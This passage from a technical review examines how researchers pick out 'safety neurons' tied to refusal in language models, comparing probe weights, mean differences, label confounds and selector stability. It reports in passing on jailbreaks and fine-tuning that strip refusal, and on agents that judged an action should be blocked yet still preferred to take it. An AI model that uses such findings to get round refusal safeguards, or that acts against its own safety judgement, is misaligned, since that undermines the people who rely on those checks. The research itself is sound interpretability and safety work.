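The fitting procedure has to choose among these solutions. If plain gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, the probe initially gives every prompt a probability of 0.5. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the first step changes the weights by

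$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{4}\,(m^{+} - m^{-}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $m^{+}$ and $m^{-}$ are the vectors of average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After one step, then, the probe ranks neurons by the difference between their two averages. As training continues, the probe concentrates on the prompts it finds hardest to classify. If it can separate the groups perfectly, its boundary slowly approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between them. An $\ell_2$ penalty has a similar effect to stopping time, because a strong penalty keeps the weights close to the difference in averages, and a weak one allows them to approach the widest-gap solution.

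Two researchers with the same model and prompts could therefore get different lists of neurons if one trained the probe for 50 epochs and the other for 5,000. The optimiser also affects the probe's weights. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its first step moves nearly every weight by the same amount.

Many software libraries start a probe's weights at small random values instead of zeros. Plain gradient descent can only add combinations of the training prompts' activations to these weights, so any part of the random start that doesn't affect the training prompts' scores stays in the final weights. This is one reason repeated runs can select different neurons.

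The covariance correction gives the same values for any two sets of weights that give every training prompt the same score, because each neuron's covariance with that score is the same for both sets. But if all the scores are exactly 1 or −1, the corrected value is just the neuron's covariance with the label, which is half the difference between its averages for the two labels. Haufe and colleagues prove the same equivalence for least-squares classifiers in general. In these cases a researcher could skip the probe and compute the averages directly.

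Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, disputed that weights are this unreliable, arguing that Haufe and colleagues' examples were special cases with weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in a resting patient's brain, divided them into two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition. Their classifiers had about 38,000 inputs (38 electrodes at 1,001 moments) but only 116 trials, so they also had far more weights than examples.

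The weights did fairly well. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes, the average cosine similarity between the weights and the true signal was 0.66. Averaging the sizes of the weights over time for each electrode raised it to 0.84. Electrodes without any signal rarely ranked among the top ten, and even more rarely when the signal was strong and spread over many electrodes. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

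This is somewhat reassuring, because harmful and harmless prompts often differ a great deal, so a probe for harm may be closer to the strong-signal case. However, neuron selectors score each weight separately, without the averaging over time that raised the similarity to 0.84. The experiment also used one patient's recordings and an artificial signal. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, attribute the difficulty of interpreting weights to weak signals, correlated inputs and high dimensionality, and language models have at least the last two. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say it is hard to know which case a particular problem falls into.

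### Ranking neurons without a probe

The simplest alternative is the mean difference, $m_i^{+} - m_i^{-}$, which is neuron $i$'s average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Dividing it by the neuron's spread gives the effect size that Li and colleagues use to rank neurons. Neither score depends on other neurons' activations.

The table gives both scores for the examples above, assuming many prompts, a noise variance of 1 in the formality example, and weights scaled as in the text.

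| Neuron | Probe weight | Mean difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal plus formality | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Formality only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of five identical neurons | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent, noisier neuron | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary activations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Activations ten times smaller | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |

The effect size ranks the neurons sensibly in every case. The mean difference still depends on units and doesn't distinguish the five reliable copies from the noisier neuron.

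Effect sizes can mislead in other situations. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, each channel's covariance with the label, which works like a mean difference, recovered both corners where the signal was present. The correlation, which accounts for spread as an effect size does, matched the true pattern less well, at 0.87. It dropped sharply in the upper-left corner, where the distractor added a lot of variation, although the signal was as strong there as in the other corner. However, they note that covariance can highlight a channel with huge fluctuations that are only slightly related to the label.

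Other groups also use such scores for refusal. According to Ying and colleagues, SafeNeuron measures the effect size and the shift in average activation. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) use mean differences in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*.

### A direct comparison on grammar

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compares probe weights with mean differences as ways to find neurons that encode grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. The study used multilingual BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in missing words, and its neurons were the 768 coordinates of each word's vector. The experiments covered nine languages and three layers, for a total of 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

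They compared three rankings:

- Linear ranks neurons by the average absolute size of their weights in a linear probe.
- Gaussian fits a probe that assumes normally distributed activations, then adds neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that helps the probe most.
- Probeless adds up the absolute differences between a neuron's average activations for each pair of labels. With two labels, this is the size of the mean difference.

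Researchers had usually judged a neuron ranking by training a probe on its top neurons and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov objected that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, because a good probe can be accurate even when the ranking is poor. They therefore tested every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, and added reversed and random rankings as controls.

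In almost half of the 156 combinations, proper rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with neurons from a random or even reversed ranking than the linear classifier was with its own top-ranked neurons, and sometimes it was the other way round. When the linear classifier could use only a few neurons, it did better with those chosen by the Gaussian ranking than with those chosen by its own. Probeless usually came third in these accuracy tests.

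Next, they changed the selected neurons and looked at the words the model produced. When they ablated neurons by setting them to zero, no ranking was clearly better than the others. They could ablate about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without affecting the output.

They had more success with an intervention they call translation. To turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one, they moved each selected neuron's activation toward its average for past-tense words, with bigger steps for higher-ranked neurons. They counted a success when the model produced the same word with a different value of the property, such as "made" in place of "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating 50 neurons chosen by the Probeless ranking succeeded for 37% of words, while ablating the same 50 succeeded for none.

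The table gives some results for layer 12. Each cell shows the success rate once changing more neurons stopped helping much, and the number of neurons changed by then.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51%, 60 neurons | 41%, 120 neurons | 46%, 30 neurons |
| Spanish number | 23%, 150 neurons | 16%, 140 neurons | 40%, 80 neurons |
| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 neurons | 16%, 110 neurons | 35%, 60 neurons |

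In the translation tests, Probeless had a higher success rate than Linear in 19 of 24 combinations in English, Spanish and French, usually with fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that Probeless tends to pick neurons the model uses, even though probes do worse with them. Probeless also caused more unwanted changes, which suggests that some of the neurons it picks also serve other purposes.

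Probeless had a less clear advantage in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where it did better in 11 combinations, Linear did better in 8, and they tied in 5. For English tense in layer 7, Linear reached 34% and Probeless 9%. Probeless was ahead again in most tests on three single-language models.

The translation test also favours Probeless. It moves each neuron by a multiple of the difference between its class averages, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences, so it produces a bigger total change for the same number of neurons. The ablation test doesn't favour Probeless in this way, and the rankings did about equally well on it. The study is therefore strong evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model uses the selected neurons, but weaker evidence that ranking neurons by the difference between class averages finds better ones. The study didn't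 test refusal, which may depend on neurons in quite different ways.

### What scoring neurons one at a time leaves out

These scores are calculated for each neuron separately, so they don't account for redundancy. In the example with five identical neurons and a noisier sixth, the top five by effect size are the five copies. Together they classify 84% of prompts correctly, the same as one copy alone, while one copy and the sixth neuron would reach 87%. This is a drawback if the goal is a short list with as much information as possible. It matters less if the goal is to find every neuron that contributes to refusal, since all five copies might.

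Both scores also miss neurons that matter only in combination with others. The formality neuron has a mean difference of zero, so it would never be selected, even if a later layer used it to cancel noise.

They can also produce far too many candidates. *Tripwire* runs a significance test on every feed-forward neuron, comparing its last-token activations on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the cutoff so that, on average, at most 5% of the neurons that pass have no real difference between the groups. But almost every neuron differs between the two groups, so the test removes few of them. *Tripwire* also drops neurons that respond strongly to ordinary exam questions, and ranks the rest by the probability that a random harmful prompt activates the neuron more than a random benign one. It then keeps a fixed number, such as 1,000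 or 2,500.

The Tripwire experiments compared this ranking with probe weights by holding the selected neurons at their average activation on harmful requests, which should make the model respond as if every request were harmful. On Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate fell from 43.0% to 3.3% with 3,589 neurons from a probe, and to 0.8% with 2,503 from Tripwire. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell to 0.1% with 10,811 neurons from the probe, and to 0.3% with 2,500 from Tripwire.

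Tripwire needed fewer neurons for a similar effect, but its ranking may not be the only reason, because only its list had gone through the exam-question filter. The intervention is also biased in a similar way to the translation test. It moves a neuron furthest, relative to the neuron's normal variation, when its harmful and benign activations are far apart, and Tripwire ranks those neurons highest.

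## What the labels teach the probe: harmful content or refusal

A probe can only learn the distinction in its labels, even if the data determines every weight exactly. NeST, Mask2Shield and NeuronGuard label prompts as harmful or harmless, without recording whether the model refused. Anything else that differs between the two groups, such as vocabulary, phrasing or the dataset a prompt came from, can help the probe tell them apart as much as harm does.

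### How a neuron can earn a high weight without detecting harm

NeST (Behrouzi et al.) compares harmful questions with reasoning problems from Natural Reasoning, so the two groups differ in subject and style as well as harmfulness.

Imagine four neurons that each output 1 when they detect their feature and 0 otherwise:

| Prompt | "How do I" phrasing | Violent words | Harmful intent | Coming refusal |
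|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I make a bomb?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "A block slides down a slope. Find its speed." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "How do I make bread?" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The bomb question inside a successful jailbreak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If every training prompt resembled one of the first two rows, the four neurons would have identical activations during fitting, and a probe with an $\ell_2$ penalty would give them equal weights. Only prompts like those in the last three rows could separate the neurons. NeST's probing data contains no jailbreaks, and a set of reasoning problems probably contains few questions about bread or Python processes.

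In real data, the phrasing neuron could get the largest weight. A neuron for weapons vocabulary fires only on the harmful prompts about weapons, while one for "how do I" phrasing could also fire on those about fraud, drugs and hacking. NeST takes the maximum over tokens, which also favours word detectors because one matching word anywhere in the prompt is enough to make the maximum high.

NeuronGuard draws both groups from BeaverTails, which should reduce differences in style and origin. The groups still differ in topic, because harmful questions in any collection are more likely to mention weapons.

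### How far words and style can take a probe

Several studies have measured how well a classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones without access to the model. They often report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that a classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.992 when separating AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Li and colleagues take a third of their harmful text prompts from AdvBench and all of their safe ones from Alpaca.

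Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, report that the words alone are enough to predict the label in many public safety datasets. On some of these datasets, a probe gets close to its best possible score after 32 labelled examples.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes rely on surface patterns. They trained linear classifiers on the last token's residual stream in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but did much worse on other datasets. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts recognised only 41.7% of AdvBench prompts as harmful.

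They then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 96.0%. The probe had apparently learned to recognise AdvBench's phrasing. The probes also flagged as harmful 40 to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process.

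When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. The models therefore contained information about harmfulness, but the training data did not push the probe to use it rather than phrasing. Some of the probe's failures on new datasets may simply reflect a shift in its scores. The study reports accuracy at a fixed cutoff, and this accuracy can collapse if all the scores shift, even when harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones.

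Probes do better when alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe training prompts, as they do in the *XSTest* dataset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on XSTest that reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a dataset by other authors, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier fell to 0.640. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. They had learned more than individual words, but they still responded partly to how harmful a prompt sounded.

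These experiments probed the residual stream and did not select feed-forward neurons. However, a probe on feed-forward neurons with the same labels could learn the same shortcuts.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Even if better data produced a probe that responded only to harmful content, the probe could still select neurons that have little to do with refusal, because a model can detect harmful content and answer anyway.

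Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, including both refused and answered prompts of each kind. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, so a harmful prompt that the model answered resembled other harmful prompts. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that follows the instruction, they grouped by whether the model refused, and the same prompt resembled harmless prompts that the model answered.

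The choice of token could therefore affect which neurons a selector finds as much as the choice of labels does. Li and colleagues record activations at the last input token, where information about the coming refusal should be strongest. NeST's maximum can come from any token, so its probes may mix information about harmful content with information about refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested whether the two signals play different roles. They added each direction to the model's activations on harmless instructions, each followed by a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm. Adding the harm direction tended to change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". This result is complicated by the fact that "No" is itself a refusal-like word. In reply to a reader, the researchers suggested that the refusal direction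 may mostly encode the words of a refusal rather than a decision to decline.

Attempts to repeat the experiment on other models had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that the harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but it reversed none in a stricter version that matched the size of the added vectors and compared them with random directions.

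Jailbreaks also separate the two signals. According to *HARC*, successful jailbreaks that give the model a persona suppress the refusal direction but leave the harm direction active. Sometimes a model fails to recognise a prompt as harmful but recognises the harmful content while writing it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found a similar gap in AI agents based on three model architectures. The agents sometimes judged correctly that an action should be blocked but still preferred to take it, even though probes could read safety information from their activations as they chose.

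### A probe that outlasts refusal

If a probe measures a model's ability to refuse, it should fail when the model loses that ability. Lee and colleagues tested this on six chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, Qwen2.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. They fitted logistic regression probes to each model's residual stream at the last token, at four depths. The 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts all came from one collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, to limit differences in style. They then fine-tuned the models in a way that disrupted refusal, and applied the original probes to the fine-tuned models' activations on the same prompts.

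The models refused more than 90% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning and at most 6% afterwards. The frozen probes still had AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, depth and training run. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.834 to 0.846 on the same prompts, and the probes scored higher in 67 of the 72 cases. Because the probes had been trained on these prompts, Lee and colleagues also tested new ones on Llama 3.1 8B. There the probes scored 0.824 to 0.942 and the word-frequency classifier scored 0.813, so the probes' advantage was sometimes small.

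Most of this separation existed before the models learned to refuse. New probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 on three pretrained models with no refusal training, and 0.946 to 0.976 on their chat versions. A selector that uses content labels would therefore probably return "safety neurons" for a model that has never learned to refuse, or for one that has stopped refusing.

Fine-tuning did change the harm signal, though. With the original cutoff, the probes' accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 cases, when guessing would give 50%. Harmful prompts still tended to score higher than benign ones, but the scores had shifted, and some probes classified nearly every prompt as benign. If later layers also trigger refusal only when the harm signal exceeds a fixed level, the shift could have helped stop the refusals. The experiment therefore shows that readable harm information is not enough to produce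 refusal, but refusal may still depend on it.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the whole state at one layer of a fine-tuned model with the original model's state on the same prompt, and repeated this as the model wrote its reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, this restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful prompts at layer 12, but on 77 to 91% at layer 15. Later layers could still produce a refusal if they received the right input, but the fine-tuned model's own state around layer 15 did not provide it, even though a probe at layer 14 could still separate harmful from benign prompts.

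A developer cannot reliably protect refusal by freezing the layers up to that point. When Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning, Llama still stopped refusing, and the depth at which they could restore refusal moved to layers 27 and 28. Freezing also failed to preserve refusal in the other five models, although it helped on some models when the training data contained only a few harmful examples.

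### Choosing better comparisons

What a probe can learn depends on how the two groups of prompts differ. The table compares some possible choices.

| Comparison | Harm differs | Refusal differs | Style differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and reasoning problems | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Refused harmful and answered safe prompts, from different datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matched pairs that differ only in harm | Yes | Mostly | Very little |
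| Refused and answered harmful prompts | Ideally no | Yes | Perhaps |
| Refused and answered harmless prompts | No | Yes | Perhaps |

Li and colleagues use the second comparison. They argue that a probe trained on content might learn about weapons instead of the safety mechanism, so they label prompts by whether the model refused or answered. But every refused prompt they keep is harmful and every answered one is safe, so harm predicts the label perfectly.

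Dropping the harmful prompts that the model answered may not change much either. In a separate evaluation, the ten models refused between 79.2% and 99.6% of harmful requests without an image. At a refusal rate of 95%, the filter would remove only 45 of 900 harmful prompts. However, the probe only supplies candidates for a causal test, so the final list of neurons does not depend on the labels alone.

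Labels based on behaviour also require a definition of refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it discusses the topic but leaves out the harmful specifics, and as an answer if it gives a warning followed by the harmful material. Simple rules often classify such replies differently. Lee and colleagues checked 91,090 replies by searching for refusal phrases and by running a safety classifier. The two methods gave different results for 9,653 replies, most of which were safe but contained no standard refusal phrase.

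Comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers would, in principle, rule out harm as the difference the probe detects. But a well-trained model answers few harmful prompts, and those may be vaguer or milder, or include a jailbreak. A probe could learn to recognise any of these differences instead. Collecting several replies to the same prompt wouldn't help, because the model computes the prompt's activations before choosing the first word of its reply, so they would be identical whether it refused or answered. Adding harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses would help, since a neuron that tracks refusal should respond to those too.

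Wu and Wei built matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests on a large scale. They had Claude rewrite requests from 31 public datasets in everyday language and write a harmless twin for each. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and its twin is about "stage money" notes. The typical pair differs in seven words. When a word kept appearing on only one side, they put it on the other side in later pairs, so that no single word would reveal the label.

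Pairs like these remove most differences in topic, length and phrasing, but a model would usually refuse the harmful prompt and answer the harmless one. The pairs therefore make the probe more likely to learn about harm, but no more likely to learn about refusal. Wu and Wei used pretrained models without refusal training. Matched pairs may also need more data than a selector normally uses. In a similar dataset of true and false statements, a probe on a 72-billion-parameter model needed about 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, and one on a 0.5-billion-parameter model needed 8,200.

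**Filtering existing data** takes less work than writing new pairs. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a word-based classifier was least able to distinguish from benign ones. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a study of whether models notice that they are being tested, removed length as a cue by sampling equal numbers of prompts of each length from two datasets. Such filters remove only the cues that the researcher thought to measure.

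### What random labels can check

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to tell whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model or just the probe's ability to memorise. In their experiments on grammar, each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. If a probe learns these labels almost as well as real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

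The simplest control test for a refusal probe would be to give every prompt a random label and refit the probe. With more neurons than prompts, the probe could still fit its training examples perfectly, but it should do no better than chance on new ones. This would show how much of the fit is memorisation.

This test would not reveal a dataset confound, because random labels are unrelated to both harm and style. A probe that had learned only to recognise Natural Reasoning questions would pass, since it would do very well with the real labels and no better than chance with random ones.

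A more useful control would keep the difference in style and remove the difference in harm. One could train a second probe to distinguish Natural Reasoning questions from the harmless rewrites in Wang and colleagues' method, such as the question about bread. If the two probes select many of the same neurons, the shared neurons probably respond to the source or phrasing of the prompts.

### Could a harm detector still matter for refusal?

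A probe trained on content labels might still find real safety neurons. A model must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before it can refuse only the harmful ones. If a neuron provides that information and later layers use it, the neuron's activity helps cause refusals, even if it is just as active on harmful prompts that the model answers.

A model could also rely on the cruder cues that the probe uses. If refusal training taught it to react to the word "kill", a neuron for violent words would be part of its refusal mechanism, and the model might refuse the question about the Python process for that reason.

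Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations across 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3 to estimate how much refusal depends on a harm signal. Swapping only the part along a single harm direction reproduced about 33% of the full effect on the refusal direction. In Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 59%, and swapping a wider range of moral content raised it to 85%. Harm therefore seems to be only one input to refusal, and its share varies between models. These experiments measured a direction associated with refusal, not actual refusals. In one test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests.

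*HARC* provides weaker evidence. Training models to activate the harm and refusal directions together cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B. But the training also included examples of refusals, so activating the directions together may not explain all of the improvement.

A researcher would have to change the activations of the selected harm detectors to show that they are an input to refusal. Lowering the activations on harmful prompts should reduce refusals more than the same change to comparable neurons outside the list. Raising them on the harmless twins should make refusals more common. Asking the model whether each request is harmful would also help. If lowering the activations stops both the refusal and the correct judgement, the neurons probably help detect harm. If the model still judges the request harmful but no longer refuses,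 the neurons probably act between recognising harm and refusing.

A test like this can miss a real effect if it intervenes too late in the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, Reblitz-Richardson found that adding harmful content at layer 16 increased the refusal signal, but removing it there had no clear effect. Removing it at earlier layers did have a clear effect, which suggests that the refusal was already determined by layer 16.

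## Whether repeated runs select the same neurons

The choice of prompts, the length of training and the probe's random starting weights can all change which neurons a selector returns. One check is to run the selector twice and compare the lists. Researchers usually measure agreement with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

### NeST's stability test

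Behrouzi and colleagues ran two versions of this check on ten models. In the first, they changed only the random seed used to train the probes and kept the prompts, activations and cutoff the same. In the second, they took the harmful prompts from a different dataset (CatHarmfulQA or LLM-LAT's harmful dataset) and kept the harmless prompts and probe settings the same.

| Model | Jaccard overlap, new seed | Jaccard overlap, new harmful prompts |
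|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.4% | 93.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 73.5% | 89.3% |
| Phi-4 | 68.4% | 91.7% |
| Gemma 2B | 78.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.1% | 91.5% |
| Average | 76.8% | 90.2% |

When two lists of equal length differ, their Jaccard overlap is lower than the share of each list that also appears on the other, because each mismatch adds two neurons to the denominator, one from each list. For a Jaccard overlap of $J$, that share is $2J/(1+J)$. The average overlap of 76.8% therefore means that about 87% of each list is shared. The lowest, 63.3%, means about 78%, and 90.2% means about 95%.

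In Qwen2.5 7B, a new seed would replace about 360 of the roughly 1,590 selected neurons. That is still far more overlap than chance would produce, since two random lists of that length, drawn from the model's million or so channels, would share about two neurons.

However, agreement between seeds doesn't show that the selected neurons are related to harm. Every run used the same prompts and labels, so any accidental patterns in them were also the same. A probe trained on shuffled labels might return nearly the same meaningless list each time, as long as the shuffled labels stayed fixed. Interpreting the 76.8% requires knowing the overlap between seeds for such a probe.

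### Why a new seed changes more than new data

In nine of the ten models, changing the seed altered the list of selected neurons more than changing the harmful prompts did, even though the seed contains no information about harm.

The likely reason is that the two probes in the dataset comparison used the same seed. If they had used different seeds, both the seed and the data would have varied, and the overlap should normally have been no higher than in the seed test. Probes with the same seed start from the same random weights, and training leaves part of those weights in place, so some of the 90.2% overlap may come from the shared starting weights.

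The shared harmless prompts probably also raise the overlap, because they are reasoning problems, and the questions in both harmful datasets differ from them in style as well as harm. Behrouzi and colleagues take the high overlap as a sign that NeST finds neurons for general harmfulness and refusal. The overlap is good evidence that the list doesn't depend on the quirks of one harmful dataset, but it doesn't rule out that some of the selected neurons distinguish short questions from reasoning problems.

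Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the disagreement between seeds mainly to neurons that are near the cutoff or redundant. The near-cutoff explanation is arithmetically plausible. If the weights in a layer follow a normal distribution, about 28% of the neurons above the cutoff of 3 have z-scores below 3.1. Shifts in z-scores between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.1 would then replace about 13% of the list, which matches the average result. Matching the result for Qwen2.5 7B would require a standard deviation of about 0.17.

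Random starting weights could easily cause shifts of this size. A common default draws them from a uniform distribution, where no value is more than 1.73 standard deviations from the mean. A starting weight in that range could push a neuron past the cutoff if training had brought it close, but isn't enough to put a neuron on the list by itself.

If this explanation is right, the frequent replacements near the cutoff suggest that the weights form a continuum, and that the cutoff of 3 separates neurons that barely differ. If the safety neurons were a distinct group with z-scores of 6 or more, small shifts would never remove them.

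Redundancy could also lead repeated runs to select different neurons. When several neurons have identical activations, gradient descent changes their weights by identical amounts, so the neuron that starts with the largest weight also ends with the largest. The seed sets the starting weights and so determines which of these neurons passes the cutoff.

Both explanations could be tested with easy checks that the stability analysis doesn't include. If borderline neurons are responsible, most neurons that drop off the list should have z-scores just below 3 in the run where they weren't selected. If redundancy is responsible, the neurons that replace them should respond to the same prompts. NeST already groups selected neurons by how similarly they respond across prompts, in order to train one shared update per group. One could therefore check whether the groups are more stable across runs than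 the individual neurons.

### Stable and wrong

A selector can return the same neurons on every run even when they are the wrong ones. A selector that always returned the first 50 channels of each layer would have a Jaccard overlap of 100%. More realistically, a selector with a systematic bias will make the same mistake every time, as the classifiers in Haufe and colleagues' simulations did when they put large weights on a corner that contained no signal.

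*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stable selectors find parts of the network that matter. The selectors rank output rows, each of which holds the weights that compute one output of a matrix in an attention or feed-forward block. Setting a row to zero silences that output. In the gate and up matrices, zeroing a row is the same as ablating a gate or up channel, but the rankings also include attention outputs and the outputs of $W_{\text{down}}$.

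They compared seven selectors, none of which uses probe weights. The following five are enough to understand the main result:

- Magnitude scores a row by the average size of its weights and uses no text at all.
- Wanda multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and adds up the results.
- MeanActivation uses the average size of the row's output.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the model's output and divides the credit for it among the rows.
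- Integrated gradients (IG) adds up how sensitive the output is to each row as the input grows from zero to its real value.

LRP and IG are called attribution methods, because they estimate how much each row contributes to a particular output.

In the first test, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the 30% of rows that a selector ranked least important and measured the model's perplexity on ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A good selector should be able to name rows that the model can lose without much damage. To measure stability, they computed the rankings from 8 text samples and again from 128, and compared the two sets of rows. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 before any rows were zeroed, were as follows:

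| Selector | Jaccard overlap, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after zeroing the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 98.1% | 360,083 |
| MeanActivation | 93.4% | 139,874 |
| IG | 75.6% | 98 |
| LRP | 63.5% | 830 |

The two most stable selectors left the model unusable, with perplexities only somewhat better than the roughly 762,000 from zeroing random rows. Magnitude, which returns the same ranking every time because it doesn't use any text, did worse than random, at about 1.05 million. Wanda's perplexity rose with more data, from about 197,000 with 8 samples to 360,000 with 128.

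Similarly, in Qwen3 8B, zeroing the rows that Wanda ranked most important did less damage than zeroing the rows it ranked least important. Across all five models tested (three Llama models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B), LRP and IG were far better than the other methods at choosing dispensable rows at this 30% level.

The experiment shows that a ranking can be highly stable and still be nearly useless for this purpose. It does not show that instability is a good sign, since IG was more stable than LRP and also did less damage. The 8 samples were also part of the 128, which probably raised every overlap.

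The second test concerned refusal in four chat models. Eswar and colleagues scored each row by its effect on the relative likelihood of opening words such as "Unfortunately" and "Sure", and looked for rows that promoted compliance more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones. They also penalised rows that were important for ordinary text. Zeroing the selected rows should make the model refuse more harmful requests.

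In Llama 3.1 8B, the attribution methods raised the refusal rate on requests involving hate or crime from a baseline of at most 49% to between 82% and 95%. Refusals of the matched harmless prompts stayed at or below 8%. MeanActivation instead cut refusals of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%. Eswar and colleagues say this happened because some of its rows support refusal.

They also checked whether LRP had merely found the right layers. For hate, zeroing LRP's rows produced a refusal rate of 81%, compared with 27% for the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer, so the choice of rows within each layer mattered.

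The edits had serious side effects. They raised wrongful refusals from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a harder set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Even the hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. The zeroed rows promoted compliance, so they are not safety neurons in the strict sense.

None of this directly measures how good NeST's neurons are. Probe weights might select better neurons than MeanActivation because they use labels, but a stability score can't show whether either method selects good ones.

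### When many different lists would do

LRP and IG both increased refusal, but using very different rows. For every model and type of harm, the Jaccard overlap between their top 1% of rows was 3 to 6%, compared with about 0.5% between LRP and a random list. Because the lists were the same length, each shared 6 to 11% of its rows with the other. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 million rows, so each list had nearly 14,000, of which more than 12,000 were not on the other list.

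Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows are sufficient to change it. They do not claim that any of these sets is necessary. The rows that the sets share might instead cause most of the change. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would distinguish the two explanations.

A made-up example shows what redundancy would mean for the search for safety neurons. Suppose 20 neurons each add 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses whenever the total is at least 10. Any ten of them are enough, which makes 184,756 possible sets, and some pairs of sets have no neuron in common. Ablating any one neuron would change nothing, because the other 19 would still be enough. (Real networks can also compensate actively for an ablated neuron, which is known as self-repair.)

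If twenty neurons contribute to a model's safety behavior and two selectors each pick ten of them at random, the two lists will share five neurons on average. That is a Jaccard overlap of about a third, even though every neuron on both lists is a real contributor. So the amount of agreement between selectors doesn't prove either one right or wrong.

In this example, "the safety neurons" could mean all 20 contributors, but there is no unique short list of the neurons responsible. NeST and similar methods return short lists by design, so if the mechanism is redundant, they would have to leave out many neurons that are as good as the ones they keep.

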